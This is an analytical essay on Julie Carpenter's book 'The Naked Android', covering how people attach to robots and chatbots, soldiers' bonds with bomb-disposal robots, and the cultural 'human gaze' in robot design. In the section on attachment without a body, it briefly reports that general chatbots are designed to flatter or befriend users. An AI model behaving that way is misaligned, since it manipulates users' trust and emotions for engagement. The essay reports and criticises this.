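# Julie Carpenter's "The Naked Android": synthetic socialness and the human gaze

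## The book, how it was researched and how it was received

*The Naked Android: Synthetic Socialness and the Human Gaze* (2024), by the social scientist Julie Carpenter, is about how people imagine, design and live with robots. The subtitle names its two main ideas. Synthetic socialness is, roughly, the social character that designers build into a machine and users project onto it. The human gaze is Carpenter's term for the cultural filters through which people design, perceive and use robots and other artificial intelligence (AI). Her central claim is that people give machines a social character drawn largely from their existing stories, religious ideas and assumptions about gender. On her website, Carpenter writes that stories about robots and AI both reflect and "actively shape" how people build these systems.

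Routledge published *The Naked Android* on 13 November 2024 under its Chapman & Hall/CRC imprint, with a copyright date of 2025, so some people call it a 2025 book. According to a library record, it belongs to the imprint's series on artificial intelligence and robotics and has 280 pages, plus 16 pages of front matter. The publisher intends it for general readers as well as scholars and professionals.

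Routledge's page for *The Naked Android* (2025) lists six chapters. The first two, "Welcome home, robots" and "Robots in the family", are about robots in domestic life, judging by their titles. "AI, robots, and the gaze of gods" is about religion. Carpenter's examples on that subject include a small Catholic robot that says prayers with people, and the golem, the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend. "Science fiction robots as metaphors, muses, and allies" is about fictional robots and what real engineers take from them. The fifth chapter is "Promises of sex robots", and the last, "The object of a robot gaze", is about people as seen by robots.

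### Robots, chatbots and anthropomorphism

The word "robot" is older than any machine we would now call one. It comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 science fiction play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, according to ASU News' *Why seeing robots in pop culture is important* (2021). Engineers today use it loosely for a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, with a program controlling at least some of what it does. Carpenter told the philosopher Jennifer Jill Fellows in an interview (Cyborg Goddess, *Transcripts for Season 4 Episode 6*) that almost everybody who uses the word has to define it first, and that people who have never worked beside a robot tend to picture one from a film.

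Carpenter describes robots as embodied AI, meaning artificial intelligence with a physical body, in the same space as the people who deal with it. A chatbot is a program without a body that converses in text or speech. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of writing to predict what text comes next. The book is mostly about robots, but Carpenter applies the idea of the human gaze to AI in general and moves freely between the two when discussing it.

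Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, as when somebody says that the printer is sulking. Researchers on human-robot interaction have recently tried to clarify the vocabulary around this word. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) limits it to human-likeness and distinguishes it from zoomorphism, which concerns animal-like qualities, and from sociomorphism, which means perceiving social capacities that are real but not human. The distinction is useful for reading Carpenter because much of what interests her is not strictly human-likeness. One of her examples is R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot that speaks in clicks and whistles. She says people find it sociable and credit it with animal traits as readily as human ones.

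### From film theory to military robots

The earliest degree on Carpenter's *CV/Résumé (highlights)* is a 1999 bachelor's in communication arts from the University of Wisconsin, with a concentration in film, radio and television theory. She then earned two master's degrees. The second, from the University of Washington in 2007, was in technical communication and human-centred design, an approach to engineering that starts from what users need and how they behave. For her doctorate, completed at the same university in 2013, she studied how American bomb-disposal personnel deal with the robots they use every day. Since 2015 she has been an external research fellow of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University, which she describes as a non-partisan organisation examining the human impact of new technology.

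Carpenter's film training matters to the book. She told Fellows that she often looks at robots as "another medium for communication", and the publisher's description likewise calls robots "mediums". She asks much the same questions about a robot that a student of film asks about an image: who made it, for which audience, and what that audience brings to it. People in robotics usually start by asking whether a machine's face or voice helps it do its job.

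Carpenter had worked on several of the book's themes for years. She began with chatbots and other web-based AI, then turned to robots after seeing the early, very humanlike designs of David Hanson, whose company Hanson Robotics later built the robot Sophia. In her 2009 conference paper *Why Send the Terminator To Do R2D2's Job*, she described androids as "rhetorical agents" whose bodies, looks and behaviour influence an audience, and she linked each of these features to what it leads users to expect of the machine. That same year she and five colleagues published a journal article on gender in humanoid robots for the home. She later wrote a book chapter on robot sex workers and, between 2018 and 2020, helped to develop Q, a synthetic voice that listeners cannot easily identify as male or female.

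The book took a while to write. An interview with Carpenter from August 2020 was already titled "Gaze and Golems", and in October 2022 the podcast *The Future of You* introduced her as writing *The Naked Android*. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. So Carpenter had conceived the book, and written at least some of it, before hundreds of millions of people began routinely talking to machines, which partly explains why its cases are mainly robots.

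### The interviews

Carpenter's evidence comes from ethnography, the study of a group of people through observation and long conversation, with attention to how they understand what they do. According to the publisher's description, every chapter contains in-depth interviews, and the interviewees make robots, live with them or make art about them. Carpenter told Fellows that she printed the transcripts whole. Most books of this kind give only a few chosen sentences within the author's interpretation. To her credit, Carpenter lets readers who doubt her reading of an interview go through the full conversation and reach their own.

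One of the builders interviewed for the book is Takeshi Koshiishi, the designer of Asimo, a walking humanoid robot that Honda developed over decades and has since discontinued. Koshiishi talked about what had inspired him and why he built it. According to Carpenter, the aim was to help older people in Japan keep living independently in their own homes. Asimo never did that work and instead became a sort of travelling ambassador for Honda. Someone who knew the robot only from its public appearances could easily think it had been built as a showpiece, so the interview adds an account of what its designer wanted it to do.

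Interviews also reveal things that nobody would have thought to ask about. Two of Carpenter's subjects, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro in Japan and Nadia Magnenat Thalmann in Switzerland, each have a robot double. Carpenter noticed that both talked about growing older while their doubles did not. A questionnaire on attitudes to humanoid robots would probably have missed this, because its writer would have needed to know in advance to ask about it.

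Carpenter's method cannot show how common a reaction is, because she sought out people for their particular experience. A roboticist who has spent a career on humanlike machines is very different from a typical member of the public. People who already share their homes with robots are also atypical, though less so, since many of them presumably wanted one. If two owners of robot doubles are struck by their own ageing, the reaction exists and is worth understanding, but finding out how many people would share it would require asking a properly drawn sample.

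Causes are even harder to establish from interviews, which matters for the book's main thesis. Carpenter reports that nearly all the robot designers refer to science fiction when they explain their work, and that parts of it are visible in their designs. This is good evidence of how designers explain their choices, but weaker evidence that science fiction led to those choices. For example, an engineer might say that a childhood comic book led to a career in humanoid robots. That may be true, or the engineer may have had several reasons, such as a good supervisor or an available grant, and may remember the comic because journalists always ask about it. A reader couldn't tell from the interview which explanation was right.

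Other evidence could help to separate them. Sketches and memos from the time of a design would show whether the engineers were already referring to the fiction when they made their decisions or only added it to their accounts afterwards. An experiment could give groups of users different stories about the same robot and compare how they then treat it. The interviews are still valuable, but the claim that stories "actively shape" machines is causal, and interviews, however frank, can make it plausible but can't establish it.

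### The title

Carpenter explains her title in the preface. She told Fellows that she put the explanation there almost "like an Easter Egg", since not everybody reads prefaces. "Naked" stands for human vulnerability, fragility and hubris, and for exposure generally. She chose "Android" partly because of how the word is used. Strictly, an android is a humanlike robot of masculine form, and its feminine counterpart is a gynoid. Hardly anyone says "gynoid", which Carpenter concedes is an awkward word, so "android" is used for both. She finds it interesting that the masculine term has remained the default when the neutral "droid" was available.

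The title also alludes to the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who wrote about being naked in front of his cat. In Carpenter's telling, Derrida was embarrassed even though he knew that the cat did not care and that he was projecting human norms, such as shame, onto an animal that has none of them.

The anecdote is apt because his embarrassment persisted even after he saw that it had no basis in the cat. Carpenter had already found something similar among the bomb-disposal personnel, who told her that a robot was only a machine but also that people got attached to it. If she is right about the pattern, explaining to people how a robot works will not by itself stop them from treating it as company.

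The comparison between robots and cats has one weakness, which is that a cat can't tell anyone what it has seen. A household robot may have a camera and send its pictures to the company that made it, and a person who feels uneasy undressing in front of such a robot is not just imagining that it can watch them.

### Reception

Two years after publication, the book appears to have drawn no independent review and no sustained discussion in the scholarly literature. Carpenter's list of her press coverage, which runs to April 2026, includes nothing recognisable as a review of *The Naked Android*, though she may have left out a hostile review or missed one. The same list has more than thirty items from September 2013 alone, most of them about her doctoral research on soldiers' attachment to their robots, in outlets as different as *The Atlantic* and *Stars & Stripes*. Grieving soldiers are an easier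 subject for a headline than cultural filters, and a scholarly book seldom gets as much press as a surprising finding, so the lack of reviews is weak evidence of the book's quality. It does mean that the book's concepts have not yet been tested by published criticism.

The fullest response so far is the interview with Fellows, who recorded it in October 2025 for her feminist technology podcast and released it on 13 January 2026. Fellows had read both this book and Carpenter's earlier one on military robots, and she quoted from the new one on air. She was most interested in the discussions of religion, which she called "really, really interesting" and connected with her education in philosophy. She recalled that when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation, one strong objection was that only humans have souls.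 Carpenter's discussion of Shinto, the Japanese tradition with a quite different view of souls and spirits, showed her how much that objection depended on where it came from.

Fellows also picked out a passage from the interview with Ishiguro. Everyone had told him that his robot double looked and behaved just like him, but he disagreed, and concluded that "I don't really know my own appearance, voice or movements". Fellows had long wondered why film characters who meet their clones recognise them at once, since she doubted that she would know herself from the outside, and she found an answer in Ishiguro's remark. The full transcripts let readers take an interviewee's observation somewhere that Carpenter did not, as Fellows did here.

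Fellows was a friendly reader. She asked Carpenter to clarify terms and confirmed that the human gaze was not supposed to be a single thing for all humanity. Her sharpest remark, aimed at her own discipline of philosophy, was that debates over robot rights use up attention owed to people who still lack full rights themselves. She did not ask how Carpenter had chosen her interviewees or what would count against the thesis. The episode is evidence that a philosopher outside robotics found the book stimulating and could use it.

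Other interviewers have mostly treated the book as a credential. Multiamory, a podcast about relationships, introduced Carpenter as the book's author in a September 2025 episode on AI and intimacy. Since publication, journalists have consulted her mainly about chatbots, including for articles in *The New York Times* and *WIRED* with headlines about ChatGPT as a lover, confidant or source of erotica. Her research has also turned to chatbots, and she has since published an article in the journal *AI & Society* on how emotional attachment to conversational AI develops over time.

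## Synthetic socialness: how a machine comes to be treated as social

Carpenter could not find a definition of "social robot", so she made a simple one. In her Cyborg Goddess interview, she defined it as any robot "that anybody projects socialness onto", because the socialness "lives in the people interacting with it". Engineers more often reserve the term for robots built to interact with people, such as one that greets visitors at a reception desk. Carpenter's definition includes a bomb-disposal robot that somebody treats as company, but excludes a companion robot that nobody responds to socially.

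Under this definition, users create almost all of a machine's synthetic socialness, though designers also contribute. Carpenter's best evidence for the users' role comes from robots that nobody designed to be liked.

### From a cue to an attachment

In Carpenter's account, the process usually starts with a cue, and speech is a powerful one. She thinks a machine that can only answer yes or no, or tell people which way to go, will still draw a humanlike response if its answers fit the situation. Shared attention is another cue. R2-D2 appears to have a mind because it swivels its head to look where its companions are looking. Lin (2016), in *Relationships with Robots*, asked Carpenter why anyone would feel affection for a robot, and she gave the example of humanlike hands. A robot may need them to pass somebody a plate of food, but they also lead that person to see the machine as slightly human.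 Movement alone may be enough. According to BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, people in one experiment treated even a randomly moving stick as if it were alive.

People then credit the machine with abilities it lacks, such as intelligence or intentions. They may later become attached to it. Carpenter distinguishes attachment from liking, which can happen at a first meeting. Attachment grows over time as people build up a history with the thing and perhaps look after it. She also told Lin that people get attached to a T-shirt or a photograph because of what it reminds them of. Nobody thinks a T-shirt has intentions, so people can evidently become attached without going through the earlier steps.

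Carpenter expects a third social category, between person and tool, to form once many people treat robots this way. She noticed that no such category existed in the military, which classes everything as personnel or equipment and, at least when she did her research, had no separate category even for its dogs. After a drunk man attacked a Pepper robot in a Japanese shop, a robot ethicist named Weng similarly argued that such machines were a "third existence" and needed their own laws, according to *A drunk man's assault on a robot raises unusual legal issues* (2015). Carpenter is more interested in manners than in law. She asks, for instance, whether it is acceptable to kick a robot and what kicking one would reveal about a person.

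### The bomb-disposal study

For her doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel, 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49. Their robots looked like small tanks with a claw arm. The smallest fitted in a backpack and could survive being thrown through a window. The robots couldn't speak or understand speech, and an operator drove them from a distance with something like a video game controller. If the robot failed, the team leader had to put on a bomb suit weighing about 100 pounds, which left the hands bare, and walk up to the explosive.

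For her dissertation, Carpenter asked each interviewee twice to define a robot, first in a written questionnaire and then in the last question of the interview. She printed both sets of answers in an appendix, and the closing answers are almost as mechanical as the opening ones. A man she calls Leon (all the names are pseudonyms) wrote "It's a tool" and later said "A tool". A few people described the robot as an extension of themselves. Carpenter herself wrote in 2013 that the two sets of answers followed similar patterns. In 2025, however, she recalled that all 22 interviewees began with a mechanical definition but "like 21 out of the 22" wavered at the end, saying that it was a machine and then that you get attached to it. The dissertation doesn't support that recollection. Marshall came closest to it when he said "I love the robot", though he then called it the greatest tool ever made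 for the job.

After twelve years, Carpenter may have merged the definitions with the stories people told in between, because the stories clearly waver between treating a robot as a tool and treating it as a companion. Jed, a 41-year-old in the Navy, described a destroyed robot as one "that's given its life to save you", then as "just a machine, a tool", and finished with "Poor little fella". Brady named his robot Elly, coaxed her with "C'mon honey" while she pulled bombs apart, and washed her down afterwards. He also said he wouldn't miss any particular robot, since the team had spares, although he would have to learn the quirks of a new one. Connor's team spent most of the week sleeping in a truck with their robot in the aisle, and the youngest member named it Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle. When a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team voted on a name for her replacement.

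Others dismissed the idea. Aaron said that if his team felt anything towards the robots, it was "anger and frustration", because the robots lost their signal or started spinning in circles for no obvious reason.

Carpenter called this mixture the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. People define the robot as mechanical but develop ways of dealing with it that don't suit a machine. She traced the differences between people to the team's culture, the operator's age, time spent with one robot, loneliness, boredom and humour. Jed had served in two teams, and only the younger, more prank-loving one named its robots. She found none of this unhealthy, and told the Center for the Study of the Drone in *The Professor of Robot Love* that the personnel had shown "very normal emotions and reactions".

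Carpenter's practical worry was that operators who were attached to a robot might hesitate. "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making," she said in PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield*. Her interviewees said attachment did not affect their decisions, and one, Rashad, pointed out that the whole reason for using robots was that they were expendable. Either Carpenter or her interviewees could be right, since people may not notice a half-second delay in themselves. Researchers could settle the question in a simulator by measuring how readily operators send their own named robot into danger, compared with a spare of the same model.

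### Funerals, names and boats

The best-known story about these soldiers is that they hold funerals for their robots. PBS reported in an update that a Reddit user had described a 21-gun salute for one, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later presented funerals with a salute as a general fact about soldiers. Carpenter has tried to correct part of this story. Personnel whose service she could verify told her that they would never bury a robot, because it is sensitive equipment and they don't leave it behind. That rules out burial but not a ceremony, and she accepts that some teams held rituals or wanted to. Her firmer evidence is a factory employee's account of broken robots arriving with letters in which the senders gave the robot's name and asked for that same one back. Brady's point about quirks could explain why they wanted the same machine, but not why they introduced it by name.

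Carpenter often hears that soldiers name boats and cars too. She answers that nobody thinks a boat has agency, whereas a team that names a robot may also, half-jokingly, bring it to the meeting after a mission. "You wouldn't include the car in a meeting or have a funeral for it," she told Fellows. But the difference seems to be one of degree. A 2025 study found that one in three Americans had named their vehicle, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy* (2026), and plenty of drivers plead with a car that won't start. Navies have long held ceremonies when a ship enters or leaves service.

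Her own material also gives reason to doubt that agency matters most. The operator controls the robot's movements and so has less reason than anyone to think that it acts on its own. Yet the operator spends the most time with it and maintains it, and one told Carpenter that he had spent more time with his robot than with his girlfriend. Shared history and care may do more to produce attachment than any belief about what the robot can do. Operators also called the robot "my hands", and some blamed themselves when it broke down. Carpenter counts this as attachment too, but it is nearly the opposite of treating a robot as a companion, because the operator no longer sees it as somebody else. A single third category would have to cover robots seen as Danielle, as a dog called Fido and as the operator's own hands.

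### Where the socialness is

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass tested the idea that "computers are social actors" in a series of experiments. In one, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favorably than those who used a different one, as if to be polite. When asked, people denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. So even a plain computer showing text on a screen can trigger social habits in people who don't believe it deserves them.

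This partly supports Carpenter, because the politeness came from the people. But Nass and his colleague Youngme Moon described such behaviour as mindless, and Carpenter noted in her dissertation that the soldiers she studied were different. They named their robots on purpose and found it funny. Both are ways of treating a machine as social, but a reflex and a deliberate joke probably need separate explanations.

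The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors determine how much people anthropomorphise. People do it more when something readily reminds them of human beings, when they strongly want to understand or predict it, and when they lack human company. Much of the bomb-disposal material fits. Lonely men in a truck gave Danielle her name, and a robot that spins unpredictably near a bomb gives people a strong reason to try to predict its behaviour. The theory is also easier to test than Carpenter's definition, which allows that anybody may project socialness onto a robot but doesn't predict who will.

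The strongest challenge to Carpenter's claim that socialness "lives in the people" comes from Morana Alač and colleagues, who studied a robot in a preschool in 2011. They found that neither the machine nor any one child's imagination was enough to make the robot come across as social. It also depended on how people and objects were placed around the robot, and on how the adults and children moved, pointed and talked. The group mattered among Carpenter's soldiers too. Jed named robots in one team but not in another, and Connor's team decided by vote. Her evidence supports the phrase well if it means that socialness lives in a group of people and its habits, but if it means that each person projects their own sense of socialness onto whatever is in front of them, it leaves out the group and the cues with which her own account begins.

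### Can a robot be a friend?

Coggins (2025) argues against human-robot friendship, and Helton's *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (2026) argues against friendship with chatbots. The classic argument for this position comes from Aristotle, who held that friends wish each other well and each knows that the other does. He therefore thought it absurd to speak of friendship with wine. On this view, a soldier can be very fond of Fido, but the two are not friends because Fido has no wishes for him.

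Carpenter can accept this with little change to her position. She told Lin that dealings with robots are "transactions and not reciprocal", and that for most people they are therefore probably an unhealthy long-term substitute for human affection. She uses the word "relationship" only for want of a better one. Her claims about attachment require only one party to have feelings, and the human does. But she can't extend her definition of socialness to friendship. A robot may become social because somebody treats it as social, but treating it as a friend doesn't give it the goodwill it lacks.

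### Attachment without a body

A chatbot has fluent language, which the bomb-disposal robots lacked, but no recognisable hands or moving head. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) apply Reeves and Nass's work to language models and suggest that people, who are used to looking for meaning in what others tell them, also find meaning and intent in a model's output. They warn that humanlike design may strengthen the effect.

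Such design is common. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already behave in ways that "engage, flatter or befriend the user". Users of the companion app Replika can pay to change theirs from a friend into a boyfriend or girlfriend, according to Science Friday. Carpenter says on her website that people's habit of forming one-sided bonds is old but that chatbots deepen it "by design", and one of her essays is titled "If not friend, why friend-shaped?" She therefore gives chatbot makers a much larger share of the responsibility than her definition of a social robot would suggest.

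Of the findings about soldiers, the importance of time carries over best. In her *AI & Society* article, Carpenter links the gradual growth of attachment to trust, dependency and governance. But a user's shared history with a chatbot is fragile because it is stored on a company's computers. According to Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI*, users whose chatbot "forgets" its past self try to bring it back with elaborate instructions or a more expensive subscription. A soldier who sent Fido away for repair and got a different robot back might have felt a similar loss.

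Chatbot users show the same double attitude. People interviewed for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* often began by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real, then described the comfort it gave them. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 users and 30 interviews, also found deep attachment among people who denied that chatbots had "real" human qualities. One explanation, reported by Neuroscience News, is that users treat the chatbot as a character in a story and so feel no guilt about resetting it. This matches the soldiers' humour rather well. It need not conflict with users' distress when chatbots forget things, since readers also grieve for characters they know are invented.

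The popular safeguard of reminding users that a chatbot isn't human therefore looks weak, because many users already say it isn't. Some policymakers now require companies to give these reminders at intervals, and researchers quoted by Michigan State University (2026) are asking how best to do it.

Silicon Canals reports a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, in which at least a third showed one or more "attachment-related behaviours". That figure may overstate attachment, because the behaviours included using polite language, which Reeves and Nass got from people after a single session with a 1990s computer. A better sign of attachment is that about 21 per cent named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets.

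Experimental evidence is less dramatic than the interviews. In 2025 Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either talk with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships compared with the games. Participants who most wanted social connection anthropomorphised the chatbot more, as Epley and colleagues would predict, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported a greater effect on their interactions with family and friends. Because people can't be randomly assigned to anthropomorphise, that last link may run in either direction. The assigned ten-minute sessions also differ greatly from choosing to confide in a chatbot every night.

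A larger trial that year, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. According to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, participants became less lonely, but they socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot, especially if they used it a lot. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused the overall changes. Heavy users also chose their own level of use, so they may have been more dependent people from the start.

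### "A Dangerous Imitation of Care"

Pillay (2026) reports that two-thirds of regular AI users turn to it at least once a month for emotional support and advice on sensitive personal matters. Carpenter's essay "A Dangerous Imitation of Care" is about people who use general chatbots as therapists. When she discussed it with Fellows in October 2025, she had a good deal of sympathy for people who can't find or afford a human therapist, but she objected that a chatbot makes no clinical assessment, lacks the user's psychiatric history and "can't pick up on cues". It is also always available, whereas a therapist tries to teach people to manage on their own. American medical privacy law doesn't cover the conversations, and if the advice does harm, the user bears the whole risk.

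Her remarks about chatbots' abilities were too sweeping, and they are even less accurate now. Current chatbots can ask about symptoms and respond to many signs of distress in what people write, and some remember earlier conversations. Already in March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth had published a trial of their therapy chatbot, Therabot, with 210 adults. Depressive symptoms fell by about half on average among the depressed users, a larger improvement than in a waiting-list group. But staff monitored those conversations, so the trial provides little evidence about unsupervised use of a general chatbot. George and Gane (2026), in *Testing AI Therapy Responses Before They Reach Patients*, also caution that a reply can sound caring and still be clinically wrong.

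Carpenter had not ruled out something like Therabot. She praised a chatbot for Syrian refugees that came in male and female versions, and that men used despite the stigma around seeking help. Her objections about privacy and accountability have held up better because they don't depend on how clever the chatbot is. Even if a model recognises despair perfectly, other people may be able to read the conversation, and it may be unclear who is responsible for bad advice.

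## The human gaze: how stories, culture and religion shape robots

Carpenter uses "the human gaze" to mean the cultural filters that shape people's idea of a machine's character when they treat it as social. A designer may give a robot a face because robots in films have faces, and a buyer may expect it to chat for the same reason, even if its job requires neither. In the Cyborg Goddess interview, she said these filters carry ideas about gender, race, ethnicity and religion, among other things, into machines. She also said that the gaze "isn't wrong". She wants to name the habit so that people can notice their blind spots.

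### From Sartre and Mulvey to robots

Carpenter credits two influences for the term "human gaze", the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre and the British film theorist Laura Mulvey. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre imagined someone peering through a keyhole out of jealousy, absorbed in the scene. Then the person hears footsteps in the corridor and is suddenly ashamed, having become something that another person can see and judge. Sartre added that the feeling of being seen may persist even if the footsteps were a false alarm.

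In "Visual Pleasure and Narrative Cinema" (1975), Mulvey argued that in Hollywood films the camera, the male characters and the audience tend to look at the women on screen from the same position, a man's, and that the women are there largely to be looked at. She relied mainly on psychoanalysis, especially Freud and Lacan, although the blog Critical Video Game Studies describes her argument as Sartre's idea applied to cinema.

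Carpenter seems to take something different from Mulvey and Sartre. Her idea that makers build their own point of view into a robot and invite users to share it is close to Mulvey. Her description of the gaze as "how we position ourselves to robots" is closer to Sartre, for whom a look sets up a relation between two parties. The Sartrean side was prominent in her 2023 discussion of the human gaze on the podcast *Algorithmic Futures*, which she summarises as covering love, intimacy and the existential need for recognition by others, "or an Other". She had been using the word "gaze" in interviews since at least 2020.

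Carpenter also changes who the gaze can harm. For Sartre and Mulvey, the look harms the person it turns into an object. A robot is already an object, so looking at it can't degrade it. If the human gaze does harm, it harms other people, such as a user whose needs the designer misjudged or a group whose stereotype the robot repeats.

"Human" is also much less specific than "male". Mulvey's term identifies whose point of view dominates, whereas Carpenter's covers everyone who looks at a robot. Carpenter told Fellows that the gaze changes with context, so a Honda engineer and an American shopper don't share one. That is surely right, but it means anyone who uses the concept still has to specify whose gaze they mean and which stories shaped it.

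### The loop between fiction, design and use

Carpenter describes the relation between people and robots as reciprocal. Stories give people expectations of what a robot is, designers who share those expectations build them into machines, and the machines then change what people expect and imagine.

Scholars of fiction had already described much of this loop. DeFalco (2025), in *Reading Robots*, treats real and fictional robots as shaping each other, and notes that engineers cite *Star Wars*, Isaac Asimov's novels and the Pixar film *Wall-E* as sources for how their robots look and behave. DeFalco also quotes the robot ethicist Alan Winfield, who calls robotics "a science born out of fiction" and considers this both a blessing and a curse, because fiction gives roboticists ideas and motivation but also leads the public to ask why they haven't delivered things they never promised.

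Honda's robot Asimo shows how the loop might work and where it is hard to verify. Its designer, Koshiishi, cited science fiction, like most of the designers Carpenter interviewed for the book. But there was also a practical need. Japan's population was ageing quickly, and its government had for decades funded robots that might help older people. Asimo could walk, climb stairs and interact with people in a friendly way.

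The idea of a humanlike robot might have come from fiction, but a humanlike body also suits a home built for people. Honda said it made the first Asimo 120 centimetres tall partly so that it could reach light switches and door handles. Fiction might have made a walking humanoid seem worth decades of research, while the height of switches and handles helped determine its size. Carpenter's claim that design reflects culture and not necessarily technical need is therefore more convincing for the decision to build a humanoid than for its measurements.

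In the last part of the loop, robots change people's expectations. But Asimo toured as an ambassador instead of working in people's homes, so people couldn't learn from it what living with a humanoid was like. A rehearsed demonstration is much like a film, and people who watched one probably learned more about what Honda hoped for than about what a robot could do in a kitchen.

Carpenter's account of Sophia, the humanoid made by Hanson Robotics, is similar. She says Sophia's answers on talk shows were scripted or came from somebody offstage, but the hosts were astonished that it seemed to converse with them, and viewers thought it was intelligent. She is also sceptical of Tesla's demonstrations of its Optimus robot mixing drinks, which she thinks the company aimed at a particular sort of man. She doubts that many such men will spend tens of thousands of dollars on a home bartender. In these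 cases, a company's staging changes people's expectations more than any experience of using the robot does.

Some experimental evidence suggests that stories affect how people treat robots. In 2015 the robot ethicist Kate Darling and two colleagues asked people to strike a small toy robot with a mallet and measured how long they hesitated. People who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel for others in trouble, hesitated longer. The link was stronger when the researchers had given the robot a story. This supports the part of the loop that concerns users, although reading a few sentences about a toy is very different from watching films over a lifetime. We can't infer from this experiment whether stories affect engineers in a similar way.

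### Robot doubles and the funhouse mirror

Carpenter compares robots to funhouse mirrors, which show people a distorted image of themselves. In her view, a robot reflects who its makers think people are, or who they would like people to be.

Carpenter's clearest cases are the two robot doubles. Hiroshi Ishiguro called his Geminoid and originally hoped to send it to meetings in his place. He was careful about the likeness, and even used strands of his own hair as a guide for the robot's. Yet he did not see himself in the finished robot, which Carpenter compares to hearing a recording of one's own voice. A person who dislikes the recording learns something from it, and may decide to speak more slowly or may carry on as before.

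A robot double is less direct evidence than a recording, because Ishiguro and his team chose how it would look and move. Carpenter compares it to "somebody's movie of you". A double also shows how a person looked in one particular year. Nadine, the double of Nadia Magnenat Thalmann, looks less like her each year and increasingly serves as a reminder of how she once looked.

The argument becomes harder to apply when Carpenter extends it from doubles to robots in general. An observer can compare Ishiguro directly with his Geminoid, but can't compare humanity with Asimo in the same way. To know that a robot distorts people, the observer needs an independent idea of what people are like, and that idea will have come through cultural filters too. The best remedy is probably to compare a robot with something more specific than humanity, such as comparing a care robot with what older people in one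 town say they need.

### Kicking robots and calling them "clankers"

Videos of people kicking robots have circulated for years, many of them from companies showing that their machines can keep their balance. Carpenter doesn't object to a kick that tests stability. But she thinks kicking a robot that screams, or one whose owner is upset by the kick, "says something about you as a person", whether or not the robot feels anything.

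Carpenter's argument requires only that kicking a robot reveals something about the kicker, which is a more modest claim than other ethicists usually make. In MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature*, Darling worries about "what happens to us if we kick the robots". Flattery's *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* examines a philosophical version of this worry, modelled on Kant's argument about animals. Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become harder towards other people, and some ethicists say the same of people who mistreat humanlike or animal-like robots. Testing whether kicking robots changes people's character in this way would require following them over time. The mallet experiment gives some support to Carpenter's more modest claim, since people's hesitation was related to their empathy.

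But what kicking a robot reveals about a person depends on what they were thinking. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) describes a young woman who kicked a four-legged robot called Stampy in the head. The Russian military reportedly used the same model. The article suggests that occasional hostility to robots may even be a sign of a healthy democracy, as governments increasingly use them to spy on and police people. So a kick might come from cruelty, frustration or political conviction, and an onlooker can't tell which from a video.

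The insult "clanker" raises the same problem. It comes from mid-century science fiction and later *Star Wars*, and people now use it for real AI systems, so it is a small example of fiction supplying the terms people use to think about machines. Carpenter watched people argue about it on the social network Bluesky. Some objected that using the word treats machines as an outgroup, and others answered that a machine can't take offence. She thought that using the word reveals something about the speaker but doesn't make them a bad person.

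In her essay "The Misdirection", Carpenter reads the insult differently, arguing that it is really about the companies and personalities who decide where AI appears and what it requires of people. I find this more persuasive for the typical case. Somebody who calls a customer-service chatbot a clanker after trying for forty minutes to reach a human is mostly complaining about the company.

### Under a robot's gaze

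Carpenter's last chapter is about robots watching people, and the publisher's description pairs this "robot gaze" with the human gaze. She explores the same theme in "Asimov Cocktail", an essay that began when somebody asked what she would say to a robot at a cocktail party. She wondered who would be watching whom. The robot might be charming while it collected her words, expressions and habits, and she might speak and move differently because she knew this. The robot's owner could then analyse or sell the data.

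The philosophers Nicola Liberati and Shoji Nagataki work in phenomenology, the study of experience from the point of view of the person having it. Their paper *Vulnerability under the gaze of robots* (2019) examines how a robot's look could leave a person exposed in their relationship with it. Carpenter shares that concern but adds a third party, the company or institution that receives what the robot records.

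I think it helps to separate feeling watched from being watched, because either can happen without the other. Sartre's person at the keyhole feels watched even if nobody is in the corridor, and a humanoid that is switched off could probably make some people feel the same. The reverse can happen with Hyodol, a soft, wide-eyed doll for older people in South Korea. It chats, reminds its owner about meals and medicine, monitors their safety with sensors and alerts caregivers if something seems wrong. Some owners call it a grandchild. They may feel no more watched than they would by a real grandchild, even though the doll records them through its sensors and voice logs.

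A robot that makes people uneasy at least prompts them to ask what it can see. The friendlier designers make its face, the less likely people are to ask, so discomfort is a poor measure of how much privacy they have lost. An older person who loves the doll might still agree to the monitoring if somebody explained it properly, and Carpenter is right to ask how fully users understand the trade.

### Prayer robots and golems

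Some of Carpenter's best examples of people approaching a machine through ideas they already have come from religion. Gabriele Trovato made SanTO, a Catholic prayer robot, in the form of a small statue of a saint. Catholics already know how to behave in front of such a statue, so the robot needs only limited conversation to make sense to them. Trovato used the human gaze deliberately. A humanoid with the same prayers and a face like Sophia's would probably seem much stranger.

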